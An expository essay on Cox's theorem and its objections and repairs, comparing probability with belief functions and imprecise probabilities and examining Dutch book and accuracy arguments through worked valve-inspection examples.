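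No finite domain can satisfy the density assumption. With n possible cases there are at most $2^n$ different statements, and so at most $2^n \times 2^n$ plausibilities of one statement given another. A finite set of numbers leaves gaps. For a single toss of a fair coin, the only plausibilities are 0, 1/2 and 1. A roll of two fair dice has 36 outcomes, so every plausibility is a fraction with a denominator of at most 36, and none lies between 0 and 1/36. Paris's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a pair of dice. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) still treats the single coin toss as a problem to be solved.

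*The Inference Framework* (2022) replies to Halpern that a discrete set of statements doesn't require a discrete scale of belief. That is correct, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Although Halpern's F is smooth over the whole range from 0 to 1, his statements use only finitely many points in it. To rule out his example, we need a reason why F should obey the grouping equation at points that no statement uses.

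### Snow's reply, and what Halpern conceded

Halpern wrote that Cox overlooked this problem. Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed in 1946 that the grouping equation holds for all x, y and z. Halpern conceded the point in his follow-up note and called his own claim a "glaring inaccuracy". Snow (1999), in a post headed *counterexample to cox*, reported the concession as an acknowledgement that Halpern had no counterexample to a theorem of Cox. The twelve cases do refute the popular version, in which the two rules and some smoothness are enough.

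Halpern thinks that Cox's explicit assumption of associativity makes the theorem less convincing. Any associative F with continuous second derivatives can be turned into multiplication by rescaling, even if it has nothing to do with plausibility. So anyone who assumes that F is associative everywhere has already assumed most of the product rule.

Besides associativity, Cox needs S to satisfy two equations at every value. One is the double-negation rule, and the other is the equation that came from working out the plausibility of "sound" in two ways.

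With all three assumptions and Paris's mild conditions, the theorem holds even for finite domains. But Halpern sees only one reason to accept the equations at values that no statement has, which is that they provably hold at some of the values that statements do have. He adds that nobody discussing Cox's theorem except Paris seems to mention the second equation for S.

Snow defends this by arguing that by 1978 Cox presented the rules of probability as relationships among variables and explicitly stated the range of values they could take. On that reading, F is a general rule for combining any plausibilities that might arise, not a summary of the plausibilities in one problem, much as the formula for the area of a rectangle applies to lengths that nobody has measured. This makes it easier to accept that F is associative everywhere, but only for a reasoner that intends to use one rule for every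 problem.

### Adding coins, or adding problems

Halpern offers two similar repairs. One is to extend the domain with infinitely many irrelevant fair coins. With ten tosses, we can build a statement whose plausibility is any multiple of 1/1024 from 0 to 1, so we can get within 0.0005 of any number in that range. More tosses get us closer. If Paris's conditions hold in the extended domain, its plausibilities can be rescaled into probabilities, and so can the original ones.

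The twelve cases have no such extension. Chains of coin statements would come as close as we like to 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5, and continuity would then force F(11/19, 3/11) to equal F(5/19, 3/5), which the original cases forbid. Leonard Savage used a similar device in his theory of rational preference. The drawback of adding coins is that the inspection system must grade coin statements nobody asked about, and grade them in a way that satisfies all of Paris's conditions.

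The other repair considers many domains, all finite, and uses the same F and S in each, because a plausibility of 1/2 should mean the same thing whether the statement concerns a valve, a die or the weather. The density assumption then requires only that, for any three numbers, some domain contains a chain whose plausibilities are close to them. Halpern regards this as perhaps the most reasonable way to recover the theorem, and it fits Jaynes's policy of starting from finite sets.

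Both repairs still exclude any reasoner with a fixed, finite number of grades of plausibility. Halpern also mentions a conjecture by Nir Friedman that would avoid extra coins and domains. It would require all plausibilities in a domain to be different, except those of certain and impossible statements. But that would rule out a fair die, since its six faces are equally plausible.

### Other replacements for density

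Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin replaced density with an assumption called refinability. Terenin and Draper describe refinability as similar to density and still meant for infinite domains, but more natural in some settings.

Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, avoid density by assigning "plausible values" to unknown numbers as well as plausibilities to statements. Suppose a valve costs £10 to inspect and another £200 to replace if it is faulty, so the total cost is unknown. Their strong rescaling axiom requires the plausible value of the total cost to be £10 plus 200 times the plausible value of a £1 payment made only if the valve is faulty. They identify the plausibility of a statement with the plausible value of a £1 payment made only if the statement is true. A £1 payment made only if A is false equals £1 minus a £1 payment made only if A is true,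 so the axiom gives the negation rule S(x) = 1 − x.

The proof of the product rule is only a little longer. It uses payments that we cancel if some statement C is false. By another axiom, the value of such a cancellable payment depends only on the payment's value given C. A fixed payment of £50 is worth £50 given C, and by rescaling, it is worth 50 times the plausibility of C if we cancel it when C is false. So any payment worth £50 given C, even an uncertain one, is also worth 50 times the plausibility of C once it is cancellable. The value of a cancellable payment is therefore its value given C multiplied by the plausibility of C.

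This proof works in finite domains and needs no continuity. Halpern's twelve cases violate its rescaling axiom. But this axiom is a strong assumption. It treats uncertain sums of money exactly as an expected value does, and it fixes the scale from the start, so it also excludes the harmless machine that stores squared probabilities. A reader who doubted that plausibilities must behave like probabilities would probably doubt this axiom too.

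Terenin and Draper use five axioms: real-valued plausibility, continuity of plausibility along sequences of statements, the conjunction rule, the negation rule, and consistency under extension. Under the last axiom, if we take two copies of a problem and combine plausibilities from the separate copies with the conjunction rule, the result must satisfy the other axioms. We can repeat this step to get as many copies as we like. This blocks Halpern's example, because a single statement can take its 11/19 from one copy, its 5/11 from another and its 3/5 from a third. Both groupings then give the plausibility of that same statement, so they must agree. Terenin and Draper also obtain countable additivity, which doesn't follow from Cox's own requirements.

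Terenin and Draper say that their version covers a pair of dice, but as stated their axioms don't seem to exclude the machine with three grades. When there are only finitely many statements, the continuity axiom requires little more than that a weaker statement never gets a lower grade, and the machine meets that requirement. Two copies of the machine also combine correctly under the minimum rule. Paris had assumed that F is strictly increasing. Terenin and Draper try to derive this from continuity, but in a finite problem continuity is too weak to support the derivation.

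### Van Horn's four requirements

Clayton and Waddington took a different approach. They started from eleven assumptions that they considered more intuitive than Cox's, and proved density and the strict increase of F as theorems. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, built on their work and cut the list to four. He treats plausibility as an extension of ordinary logic. A reasoner has a premise, which contains all its information, and asks how plausible some statement is given that premise. He requires that:

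1. Replacing the premise with a logically equivalent one changes nothing, and neither does replacing the statement with one that is equivalent given the premise.
2. Defining a new symbol doesn't affect the plausibility of statements that don't use it.
3. Adding irrelevant information to the premise changes nothing. Information is irrelevant if it is free of contradiction and shares no symbols with the premise or the statement.
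4. If A implies B given the premise, but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

Van Horn doesn't assume that plausibilities are real numbers, or even that we can always compare two of them. He has no negation rule, conjunction rule, continuity or density. The four requirements nevertheless fix every plausibility, up to a change of scale:

$$P(A \mid X) = \frac{\#(A \text{ and } X)}{\#(X)}$$

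Here # counts the truth assignments (ways of marking each symbol true or false) that make the statement true. Suppose the premise X is that a valve has a crack, a leak or both. Three truth assignments satisfy it, and "crack" is true in two of them, so the probability of a crack is 2/3.

The proof can follow the same example. Let $t_1$ stand for "crack and leak", $t_2$ for "crack only" and $t_3$ for "leak only". By requirement 2, adding these definitions doesn't change the plausibility. Given the premise, exactly one of the new symbols is true, and "crack" is equivalent to "$t_1$ or $t_2$". We can now reverse the definitions, defining "crack" as "$t_1$ or $t_2$" and "leak" as "$t_1$ or $t_3$". The old symbols are now just abbreviations, so requirement 2 lets us drop them. This leaves the plausibility that one of two named cases is true, given that exactly one of three is. Any other question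 with counts of 2 and 3 reduces to the same form, so it has the same answer.

The next step adds the irrelevant information that a coin has landed either heads or tails, which turns two cases out of three into four out of six. By requirement 3, the plausibility stays the same, so only the ratio matters. By requirement 4, a larger ratio means a strictly higher plausibility, because adding a case to a statement makes it weaker. Plausibilities are then in the same order as the fractions from 0 to 1, and the sum and product rules follow from counting. Van Horn also checks that the ratio meets all four requirements, which shows that the requirements don't contradict one another.

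The three-grade machine meets requirements 1 to 3 but fails requirement 4 because it gives "cracked" and "cracked or leaking" the same grade. No finite number of grades would be enough, since we can write an arbitrarily long chain of statements in which each implies the next but is not implied by it.

As for the twelve cases, Van Horn says that Halpern assumes a separate plausibility function for each domain. Van Horn's system has an unlimited supply of symbols and uses a single function for every problem, so the theorem applies to a reasoner even when its current problem is small.

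### Two faulty valves and a third

Van Horn's result seems to rule out learning from experience. Take three unrelated symbols, "valve 1 is faulty", "valve 2 is faulty" and "valve 3 is faulty", and a premise that contains no information about them. Valve 3 is faulty in four of the eight truth assignments, so the probability that it is faulty is 1/2. If we then learn that valves 1 and 2 are faulty, two assignments remain, and valve 3 is faulty in one of them. The probability is still 1/2, and it would be 1/2 even if we had found a thousand other valves faulty.

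The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct a logic of induction, rejected this way of counting for that reason. He said it amounted to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Under the measure he proposed instead, the probability that the next valve is faulty starts at 1/2, rises to 3/4 after two faulty valves, and approaches 1 after many. This measure violates requirement 3 because it makes facts about valves 1 and 2 relevant to valve 3 when the premise doesn't connect them.

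Van Horn answers that if we expect one valve's condition to be evidence about another's, we must know something that links them, and this knowledge belongs in the premise. He shows how to add it using extra symbols. In a small version, the premise is that none, half or all of the valves in the batch are faulty, and that every valve is in one of two hidden states. A valve is sound in both states if none are faulty, faulty in one state and sound in the other if half are, and faulty in both if all are.

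With three valves, this premise allows 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 truth assignments. Valve 3 is faulty in 12 of them, so we start from 1/2 as before. If valves 1 and 2 are found to be faulty, 10 assignments remain. The whole batch is faulty in eight of these, and half the batch is faulty in the other two. Valve 3 is faulty in nine of the 10, so the probability that it is faulty rises from 1/2 to 9/10. With a finer range of possible shares and more hidden states, the probability after two faulty valves approaches Carnap's 3/4.

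This defence works, but it makes whoever writes the premise responsible for choosing the cases. Counting each share of faulty valves as equally possible was a choice, and a premise with more cases for the low shares would have led to slower learning. To reproduce the factory's record of 2% faulty, the premise must include about fifty hidden states, only one of which is faulty, and logic alone doesn't supply those states.

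The count also changes with the distinctions in the premise. If the premise is only that a valve is either faulty or sound, the probability that it is faulty is 1/2. If the premise is that the valve is exactly one of sound, cracked or leaking, the probability is 2/3. Van Horn can reply that these are different premises, and extra detail does sometimes matter. In Joseph Bertrand's box problem, each of three boxes has two drawers with a coin in each. One box holds two gold coins, another two silver coins, and the third one of each. You open a drawer in one box and find gold. Counting only the possibilities for that box gives a probability of 1/2 that its other drawer holds gold, whereas counting the arrangements of all three boxes gives the correct answer, 2/3. But it is hard to believe that a valve becomes more likely to be faulty just because we learn that faults come in two kinds.

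Van Horn also leaves open whether a premise made of propositions can express everything a reasoner knows, including loose associations between things. His theorem applies to reasoners whose knowledge can be expressed that way, in problems that are finite or limits of finite ones.

### The price of a valid theorem

The step from Cox's requirements to probability is valid only with extra assumptions. Paris, Halpern and Van Horn require the reasoner to handle more than the problem at hand, by adding infinitely many statements, irrelevant coins, other domains or an unlimited language. Cox's 1946 assumptions and Dupré and Tipler's axioms work within a single finite problem, but they assume more of the arithmetic of probability from the start. Halpern doesn't suggest giving up probability, which he thinks has many other justifications.

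How much this matters depends on the machine. A general-purpose reasoner has to combine plausibilities about subjects its designers never listed, so it is reasonable to require the same rules for all of them, and the theorem then applies. That reason doesn't extend to an inspection system with a fixed list of statements and three warning lights. Such a system can ignore probability without contradicting itself, but it could not show the operator that a repair kit for cracks and leaks is more likely to be needed than a kit for cracks alone.

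## Must a reasoner accept Cox's requirements?

Anyone who grants the mathematics and still rejects Cox's conclusion has to reject one of his requirements, and each of them has opponents.

### One number for every statement

A reasoner that gives every statement a single number can compare any two statements. "This valve design has a flaw" must be more plausible than "the supplier will go bankrupt within ten years", less plausible, or exactly as plausible. Halpern (1999) calls real-valued belief "a strong assumption", and Van Horn says it is arguably what most divides Bayesians from their rivals.

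An example with two coins shows why people resist putting all plausibilities on a single scale. You have tossed the first coin thousands of times, and it lands heads half the time, but you know nothing about the second. With no reason to favour either side, you give heads 1/2 for both coins, though only the first number is based on any tosses. Now suppose someone files the first coin until it lands heads 50.1% of the time. On a single scale, heads on the filed coin is now more plausible than heads on the unknown one. Many people would say they still can't rank the two, because a tenth of a percentage point is trivial compared with what they don't know about the second coin. That means they didn't consider the two equally plausible to begin with, since any advantage would then have broken the tie.

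A Bayesian can reply that 1/2 is only one of the numbers you hold about each coin, and that the others differ. Suppose you treat every long-run share of heads, from 0 to 1, as equally plausible for the unknown coin:

| Statement | Fair coin | Unknown coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on the next toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads on both of the next two tosses | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, after one head | 1/2 | 2/3 |
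| Heads, after ten heads in a row | 1/2 | 11/12 |

In *Re: About Cox approach*, a message to a mailing list where researchers were debating the theorem, Laskey (1999) prefers this treatment, which she calls higher-order probability. It still yields a single probability, but one that new evidence can change dramatically. This also affects decisions, since you might pay for a few practice tosses before betting on the unknown coin but not before betting on the fair one, where they would teach you nothing.

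You can use probability to tell the two coins apart, but the right-hand column depends on what you assume about the unknown coin. If you suspected that it had either two heads or two tails, you would also start at 1/2, but a single head would make you certain that it had two heads.

Davis compares two cases with the same structure, one about the sex of Roman Catholic priests and the other about the sex of babies born in Brazil last year. In the first, people who don't know that all priests are men look at photographs of priests, all of whom are men. Suppose they begin by giving a probability of 10% to "all 400,000 priests are men" and 10% to "none are", and spread the rest evenly over the proportions in between. After eleven photographs, they give 60% to "all are men". If they instead treat each priest's sex as a separate toss of a fair coin, they learn nothing about the other 399,989 from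 the eleven photographs. The coin-toss model is absurd for priests but about right for the babies. Cox's requirements permit either model in either case.

Davis also doubts that people have a stable number in mind before someone asks for it, since a different way of asking may produce a different number. This matters less for a machine, because its designer can make it store one. Van Horn defends the single number on practical grounds. It is the simplest option, and it lets a reasoner choose the action with the best expected result. Theories that assign two numbers to each statement have no equally simple rule for choosing an action.

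### Is there life around Sirius?

Glenn Shafer, whose 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* launched a rival approach called belief functions, objected that probabilities can't express complete ignorance. Van Horn quotes his example of whether there are living beings in orbit around the star Sirius. If we know nothing and treat "life" and "no life" alike, each gets probability 1/2. But if we list three possibilities (life, planets without life, and no planets) and treat them alike, life gets 1/3, although we have learned nothing about Sirius.

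The same thing happened when we split a valve's faults into cracks and leaks. Van Horn replies that the two lists express different information, since anyone who uses the longer one must know that life needs a planet. The arithmetic supports him. Someone who didn't know this would have to list four possibilities: life with planets, life without planets, planets without life, and neither. Two of the four include life, so its probability is again 1/2. Ruling out "life without planets" leaves three possibilities, only one of which includes life, so the probability falls to 1/3.

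But if we add that life needs water, and water needs a planet, the probability of life falls to 1/4, though we knew about water all along. In Shafer's theory, a reasoner with no evidence gives both "life" and "no life" a degree of belief of 0, and dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't change either number.

### A witness who may be unreliable

In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He wanted a reasoner to be able to commit part of its belief to a statement and leave the rest uncommitted, as we might when a witness may be unreliable.

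Suppose a factory worker says that a valve is faulty, and the probability that he is reliable is 0.8. If he is reliable, the valve is faulty. If he isn't, his report is no evidence either way about the valve. The report therefore supports "faulty" to degree 0.8 and "sound" to degree 0. The remaining 0.2 supports only "faulty or sound", which is true in any case.

Before the worker's report, we had no evidence, so "faulty" and "sound" both had support 0. After it, "sound" still has support 0, but its negation, "faulty", has support 0.8. This breaks the negation rule, because no function S can map 0 to both 0 and 0.8. A reasoner that grades support has to store two numbers for each statement, the support for it and the support against it.

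Support from independent witnesses is easy to combine. If a second, equally reliable worker also says the valve is faulty, "faulty" lacks support only if both workers are unreliable. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the support for "faulty" rises to 0.96. Bishop George Hooper stated this rule in the seventeenth century.

Philippe Smets, who developed his own version of Shafer's theory, gave another example against the negation rule in *About Cox approach* (1999). In it, you hear a stranger cough behind a door. Coughing is common among people without lung cancer and more common among people with it, so your belief that he has lung cancer rises slightly. If beliefs are probabilities, your belief that he doesn't have it must fall by the same amount, but Smets thinks it should not change. Van Horn (1999) replied that exactly one of the two statements is true, so evidence for one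 is evidence against the other, and that denying this contradicts deductive logic.

Laskey, who doesn't advocate belief functions, explained why there is no contradiction. In her example, you start with a belief of 0.000001 in lung cancer, 0.95 against it and 0.049999 uncommitted. The cough moves 0.000009 of the uncommitted belief to lung cancer and leaves the 0.95 unchanged. She compared this to deductive logic, where a statement may have neither a proof nor a disproof, so a proof can be found later without removing a disproof.

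Van Horn then narrowed his claim. He wrote that the negation rule applies only to theories that represent plausibility with a single number, and he asked Smets whether his real objection was to using a single number.

I think the disagreement comes from grading different things.

Any credibility that "cancer" gains has to come from "no cancer", since exactly one of them must be true. The loss can be tiny. If one man in a thousand has lung cancer, and coughing is twice as common among men who have it as among men who don't, a cough lowers the probability of "no cancer" from 99.9% to 99.8%. The negation rule suits credibility but not support, because the amount of evidence for "no cancer" doesn't have to fall when the evidence for "cancer" grows.

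### The numbers a Bayesian has to add

A Bayesian can also handle the worker's report, but needs to know how plausible a fault was beforehand and how often an unreliable worker would say "faulty" whatever the state of the valve. By the factory's figure, 2% of valves are faulty. The probability of a fault after the report is then about 16% if an unreliable worker says "faulty" half the time, 9% if he always says it, and 46% if he says it one time in ten.

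A reasoner may have no evidence for the single number that Cox requires. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer discusses three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, one of whom will be executed. Art gives each of them a 1/3 probability of being the one. A guard, who may not reveal Art's fate, tells him that Carl will go free. If Bob is the condemned man, the guard had to name Carl. If Art is, the guard could have named Bob or Carl, so Art's new probability of dying depends on how the guard would have chosen. It is 1/3 if the guard would have picked at random, 1/2 if he would certainly have named Carl, and 0 if he would certainly have named Bob. Shafer says that if Art has no idea how the guard would choose, he has no good Bayesian argument.

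Leaving the number out also has a drawback. To combine the worker's report with the factory's records, Shafer uses a rule from the statistician Arthur Dempster, which multiplies the weights of independent pieces of evidence, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. "Reliable worker" and "sound valve" contradict each other, so that combination is discarded. This leaves 0.02 for "faulty" and 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.196 for "sound", so "faulty" gets 0.02/0.216, or 9%. This matches the Bayesian answer for a worker who always says "faulty" when he is unreliable, but the rule gives the same 9% for any other worker unless we build his habits into the model. Laskey avoids belief functions because she isn't convinced that Dempster's way of updating is justifiable. The alternatives she knew of tended to produce intervals that were too wide and hard to narrow with evidence.

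### One rule for every "and"

Belief functions also break the conjunction rule, which is a reason to doubt that one function F can work in every case. Suppose a worker who is reliable with probability 0.8 reports that a valve is cracked and a pump is overheating. "Cracked" has support of 0.8. If we confirm the crack, Dempster's rule still gives "overheating" support of 0.8. The two statements together also have support of 0.8, because both are true if the worker is reliable.

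Now suppose that two independent workers, each reliable with probability 0.8, report one fact each. Each fact again has support of 0.8, but the reports establish both facts only if both workers are reliable, so the support for the two together is 0.64. F would have to return both 0.8 and 0.64 for the same pair of inputs.

A Bayesian would say the inputs should differ. If one worker made both reports and was right about the crack, he is more likely to be reliable, so overheating becomes more credible. Suppose the two statements are independent, each with prior probability 1/2, and an unreliable worker reports at random. With one worker, the probability of "cracked" is 0.90 and that of "overheating" given "cracked" is 0.944, so their product is 0.85. With two workers, both probabilities are 0.90, so the product is 0.81. The product rule works in both cases because the reasoner also learns about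 the witness.

Van Horn defends a single F on the grounds that a logic should work everywhere. He argues that mathematicians would have struggled to make progress if every new field had needed its own rules of logic. He also answers Halpern's complaint that a small problem has only a few plausibilities. Suppose all we know about a point is that it lies on the edge of a right-angled triangle of a given width and height. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly with the height, so even one statement can have a continuous range of plausibilities, depending on our information. Neither argument proves that a suitable rule exists for every kind of grade.

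### Vague and undecided statements

Cox's requirements tie plausibility to classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, so "A or not-A" is always true (the law of excluded middle). Cox's double-negation rule, S(S(x)) = x, also comes from classical logic.

Colyvan (2004) examines these logical assumptions in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* and concludes that the theorem doesn't show probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. According to Vukutu's blog post *Limits of Bayesianism*, which summarizes the argument, Colyvan finds the assumptions inappropriate in many areas where people are uncertain.

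Vague statements are one difficulty. A valve that has lost a little metal may be neither clearly worn nor clearly not worn, and measuring it more precisely wouldn't settle the matter. Another difficulty is undecided statements, such as "this control program will eventually stop on every input" when nobody can prove or disprove it. In intuitionistic logic, a statement counts as true only if there is a proof of it, so "it stops or it doesn't" isn't automatically true, and refuting a denial doesn't prove the original statement. A reasoner who uses this logic has no reason to accept S(S(x)) = x. Vukutu finds it ironic that Kolmogorov, who axiomatized probability, also helped to axiomatize intuitionistic logic.

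Defenders can answer that the theorem claims only to extend classical logic, which is how Van Horn (2017) presents his own version. His earlier guide distinguishes plausibility from degrees of truth. If you see Jim sitting at a table, "Jim is over six feet tall" is uncertain, but it is either true or false. "Jim is tall" may be only somewhat true even after you have measured him. Cox's theorem covers the first statement. To use a vague remark as evidence, Van Horn suggests replacing it with a statement that is either true or false, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall".

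An engineer could similarly define "worn" as having lost more than half a millimetre of metal. That is often good enough, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the theorem then applies to that definition and not to the original word. Shafer's objection doesn't depend on vague words. As Laskey notes, belief functions keep the law of excluded middle, so a reasoner can accept all of classical logic and still reject the negation rule.

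### What Cox thought he had shown

After Halpern conceded in May 1999 that Cox had stated his assumption about associativity, Snow raised what he called a more persistent problem. He said later writers had "misinterpreted" Cox's work "as legislation" that obliges everyone to use a single probability distribution. Snow held that Cox's framework could accommodate many popular non-Bayesian methods.

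In *smets on cox*, Snow (1999) understood Cox to hold that whether one number can completely describe a belief depends on what beliefs are like, which no argument from first principles can settle. On this view, a simple description may leave something out, but Newton's physics was also incomplete, and it has lasted because it describes something important simply and well enough. In another message, Snow wrote that Cox's theorem is an excellent justification of subjective probability but "confers no monopoly" of reasonableness on orthodox Bayesian methods.

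Snow thinks it plausible that Cox saw the limits of his own argument because, as a physicist in the early twentieth century, he must have noticed what happened to Newton's theory. That inference is guesswork, but Cox's reading provides firmer evidence. Snow (1999), in *cox query from Bruce*, notes that Cox called himself heavily influenced by John Maynard Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability*, and Keynes denied that all probabilities have numerical values or that we can always compare them.

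Van Horn (1999) answered that Cox's views hardly mattered, because ideas should be judged on their merits, and that he found Jaynes's arguments very convincing. Halpern (1999) agreed that Cox's views were irrelevant but found Jaynes no more convincing than Cox, although he called himself "a fan of probability". He wanted anyone who relied on such an argument to list its exact assumptions. They were right that Cox's intentions can't settle the matter, but Snow's point about completeness doesn't depend on those intentions. The theorem constrains descriptions that use one number, but it can't show that one number is enough.

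### Which reasoners the theorem binds

Cox's theorem is conditional on its requirements, and different requirements lead to different theories. Van Horn mentions that Smets has proposed a set from which belief functions follow, much as probability follows from Cox's.

The theorem applies to a reasoner that rates the credibility of each statement with one number, considers only statements that are definitely true or false, and uses the same rules for every subject. The Predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues is meant to be roughly this kind of reasoner. So is any general-purpose system that answers questions with a single percentage intended to be read as a degree of belief.

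Cox's theorem doesn't apply to a machine that keeps separate scores for the evidence on each side. Such a machine could score a valve that nobody has examined 0 for "faulty" and 0 for "sound". If two workers, each reliable with probability 0.8, disagreed about a second valve, Dempster's rule would give 0.44 to each side. A single number might be 1/2 for both valves, but the operator needs to order a test for the first and find out why the workers disagree about the second.

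The factory still has to ship or scrap each valve. Smets accepts that this decision requires a probability, and his model produces one when the decision is due. But he maintains that the usual arguments justify probability only for making decisions, and that they would apply to beliefs only if holding a belief always involved making a decision.

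## Do betting and accuracy arguments require a single probability?

Someone who rejects Cox's requirements still has to answer two other arguments for probability. In the betting argument, a reasoner whose numbers break the rules of probability will accept bets that together lose money for certain. In the accuracy argument, different numbers would be closer to the truth than that reasoner's, whatever the truth turns out to be. Neither argument assumes Cox's negation rule or conjunction rule.

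Suppose the inspection system assigns 0.3 to "fault" and 0.6 to "no fault". There may be a reason to leave the other 0.1 unassigned, as Shafer's belief functions do when the evidence is incomplete.

### A certain loss

The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the betting argument in passing in the 1920s, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. A one-unit bet on a statement pays 1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. The argument treats the system's number for a statement as its fair price for that bet, the price at which it will either buy or sell.

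A customer buys a bet on "fault" for 0.3 and a bet on "no fault" for 0.6, and the system collects 0.9. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the system pays out 1 and loses 0.1 whether or not there is a fault. If its numbers had added up to more than 1, the customer would have sold it both bets instead. Philosophers call a combination of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

The machine with three grades fares worse. It gives 1/2 to "cracked", 1/2 to "leaking" and 1/2 to "cracked or leaking". So it will buy separate bets on the first two for a total of 1, and sell a bet on "cracked or leaking" for 1/2. If the valve has either fault, the machine wins 1 on one bet and pays out 1 on another. If the valve is sound, none of the bets pays. Either way, the machine loses 1/2 overall.

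Following the rules of probability removes this danger. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) states de Finetti's theorem in both directions: a finite list of stated probabilities avoids a sure loss if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them. Andrews also measures how badly a list fails by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with stakes totalling one unit. Against 0.3 and 0.6, the bettor does best by staking half a unit on each, which guarantees a profit of 0.05.

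Andrews suggests using this measure to check AI systems because it doesn't require knowing which events happened. He warns that a system can pass the check and still have terrible beliefs, as the inspection system did when it assumed that one valve in 10,000 was faulty.

### What the betting argument assumes

The system could avoid the loss by refusing to bet. If it does bet, it may never meet a customer clever enough to exploit it, or it may meet one who makes the opposite mistake and sells it both bets for a total of 0.9, guaranteeing it a gain of 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses these objections and reports that the philosopher Alan Hájek calls the guaranteed gain a "Czech book".

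Hájek repairs the argument by letting reasoners accept bets that look better than fair. A coherent reasoner who thinks a fault 35% likely will then buy the same two bets at 0.3 and 0.6, because each costs less than it is worth to him. He gets the same certain gain without exposing himself to the certain loss.

Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and the argument is better understood that way than as a warning about losing money. The two bets together are certain to pay 1, but the system values them at a total of 0.9 when it prices them separately, which is a mistake even if nobody ever trades with it.

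But it is a mistake only if prices ought to add. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates two premises. The first is that a reasoner with degree of belief p in a statement ought to pay p for a one-unit bet on it. The second, the Package Principle, is that a reasoner who ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another ought to pay X + Y for both. A system could price bets on "fault" at 0.3, "no fault" at 0.6 and the pair at 1, and refuse to sell the pair for 0.9. It would violate the Package Principle, but this customer could not exploit it.

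The Package Principle is reasonable for small sums but can fail for large ones, because a firm that could survive losing either of two bets, but not both, has a reason to pay less for the pair than the sum of their separate prices. Keeping the stakes small avoids this problem. A more basic objection is that the principle is additivity for prices, so a reader who doubts additivity for beliefs may doubt it too.

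### Closer to the truth either way

In 1998, the philosopher James M. Joyce published an argument for probability based on how far a reasoner's numbers are from the truth, with no mention of money. If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, we can measure the error by squaring the gap for each statement and adding the squares.

If the valve is faulty, the error of 0.3 and 0.6 is 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85. If it is sound, the error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The pair 0.35 and 0.65 does better in both cases:

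| Numbers for "fault" and "no fault" | Error if faulty | Error if sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.245 |

We can see why by plotting each pair of numbers as a point, with the two possible truths at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. The point on the line nearest to (0.3, 0.6) is (0.35, 0.65), and by Pythagoras' theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each end by 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Once a pair is on the line, it can't get closer to one end without getting further from the other.

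Joyce's argument needs the premise that a reasoner shouldn't hold numbers when others are certain to be more accurate, and it needs a suitable measure of accuracy. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, both pairs have an error of 1.3 when the valve is faulty and 0.7 when it is sound. The errors in the two cases add up to 2 for any pair of numbers between 0 and 1, so no pair can be more accurate than another in both cases, and the argument fails.

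A good reason to reject the unsquared measure is that it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who is 70% confident of rain expects an error of 0.42 if she reports 0.7, but only 0.3 if she reports 1. With squared error, she expects 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.3 from reporting 1, so she does best by reporting her actual confidence. A score is strictly proper if everyone with a probability expects to do best by reporting exactly that probability. But this test considers only forecasters who already have probabilities, so someone who prefers 0.3 and 0.6 can ask why we should use it to decide how to score him.

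A pair of numbers can also be badly wrong without another pair beating it in every case. The factory's records support 0.02 and 0.98, but that pair doesn't beat 0.3 and 0.6 in both cases, because its error rises to about 1.92 if this valve is faulty. The accuracy argument is a reason for the system to move to a coherent pair, but not a reason to consult the records.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

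De Finetti assumed that if you won't buy a bet at some price, you must be willing to sell it at that price. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley built a full theory without it in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probabilities explains how dropping the assumption changes the betting argument.

Suppose 0.3 for "fault" and 0.6 for "no fault" are only the highest prices at which the inspection system will buy those bets. Buying a bet on "no fault" for 0.6 gains 0.4 if the valve is sound and loses 0.6 if it is faulty. Selling a bet on "fault" for 0.4 has the same results, so the system should accept that trade too. By the same reasoning, it should sell a bet on "no fault" for 0.7.

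| Bet | Buys at up to | Sells from |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| No fault | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The customer now has to pay 1.1 for both bets, which together pay him 1. At prices between 0.3 and 0.4, the system doesn't trade the "fault" bet. No other combination of trades guarantees the system a loss either. At a 35% probability of a fault, every trade it accepts has an average result of zero or better, so any combination does too, whereas a certain loss would have a negative average.

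A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of uncertainty. The lower probability of a statement is the smallest value that any function in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. For our system, the set could contain every function that assigns a fault a probability between 0.3 and 0.4. The lower probabilities are then 0.3 for "fault" and 0.6 for "no fault", the same numbers that looked irrational as fair prices.

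Walley's coherence conditions require the reasoner to accept bets that are certain to gain and refuse bets that are certain to lose. They also allow it to combine bets it accepts and multiply their stakes. Buying prices meet these conditions if and only if they are the lower probabilities of some credal set, or their equivalents for more complicated bets. A weaker form of the Package Principle still holds, in which a pair of bets is worth at least the sum of their separate buying prices.

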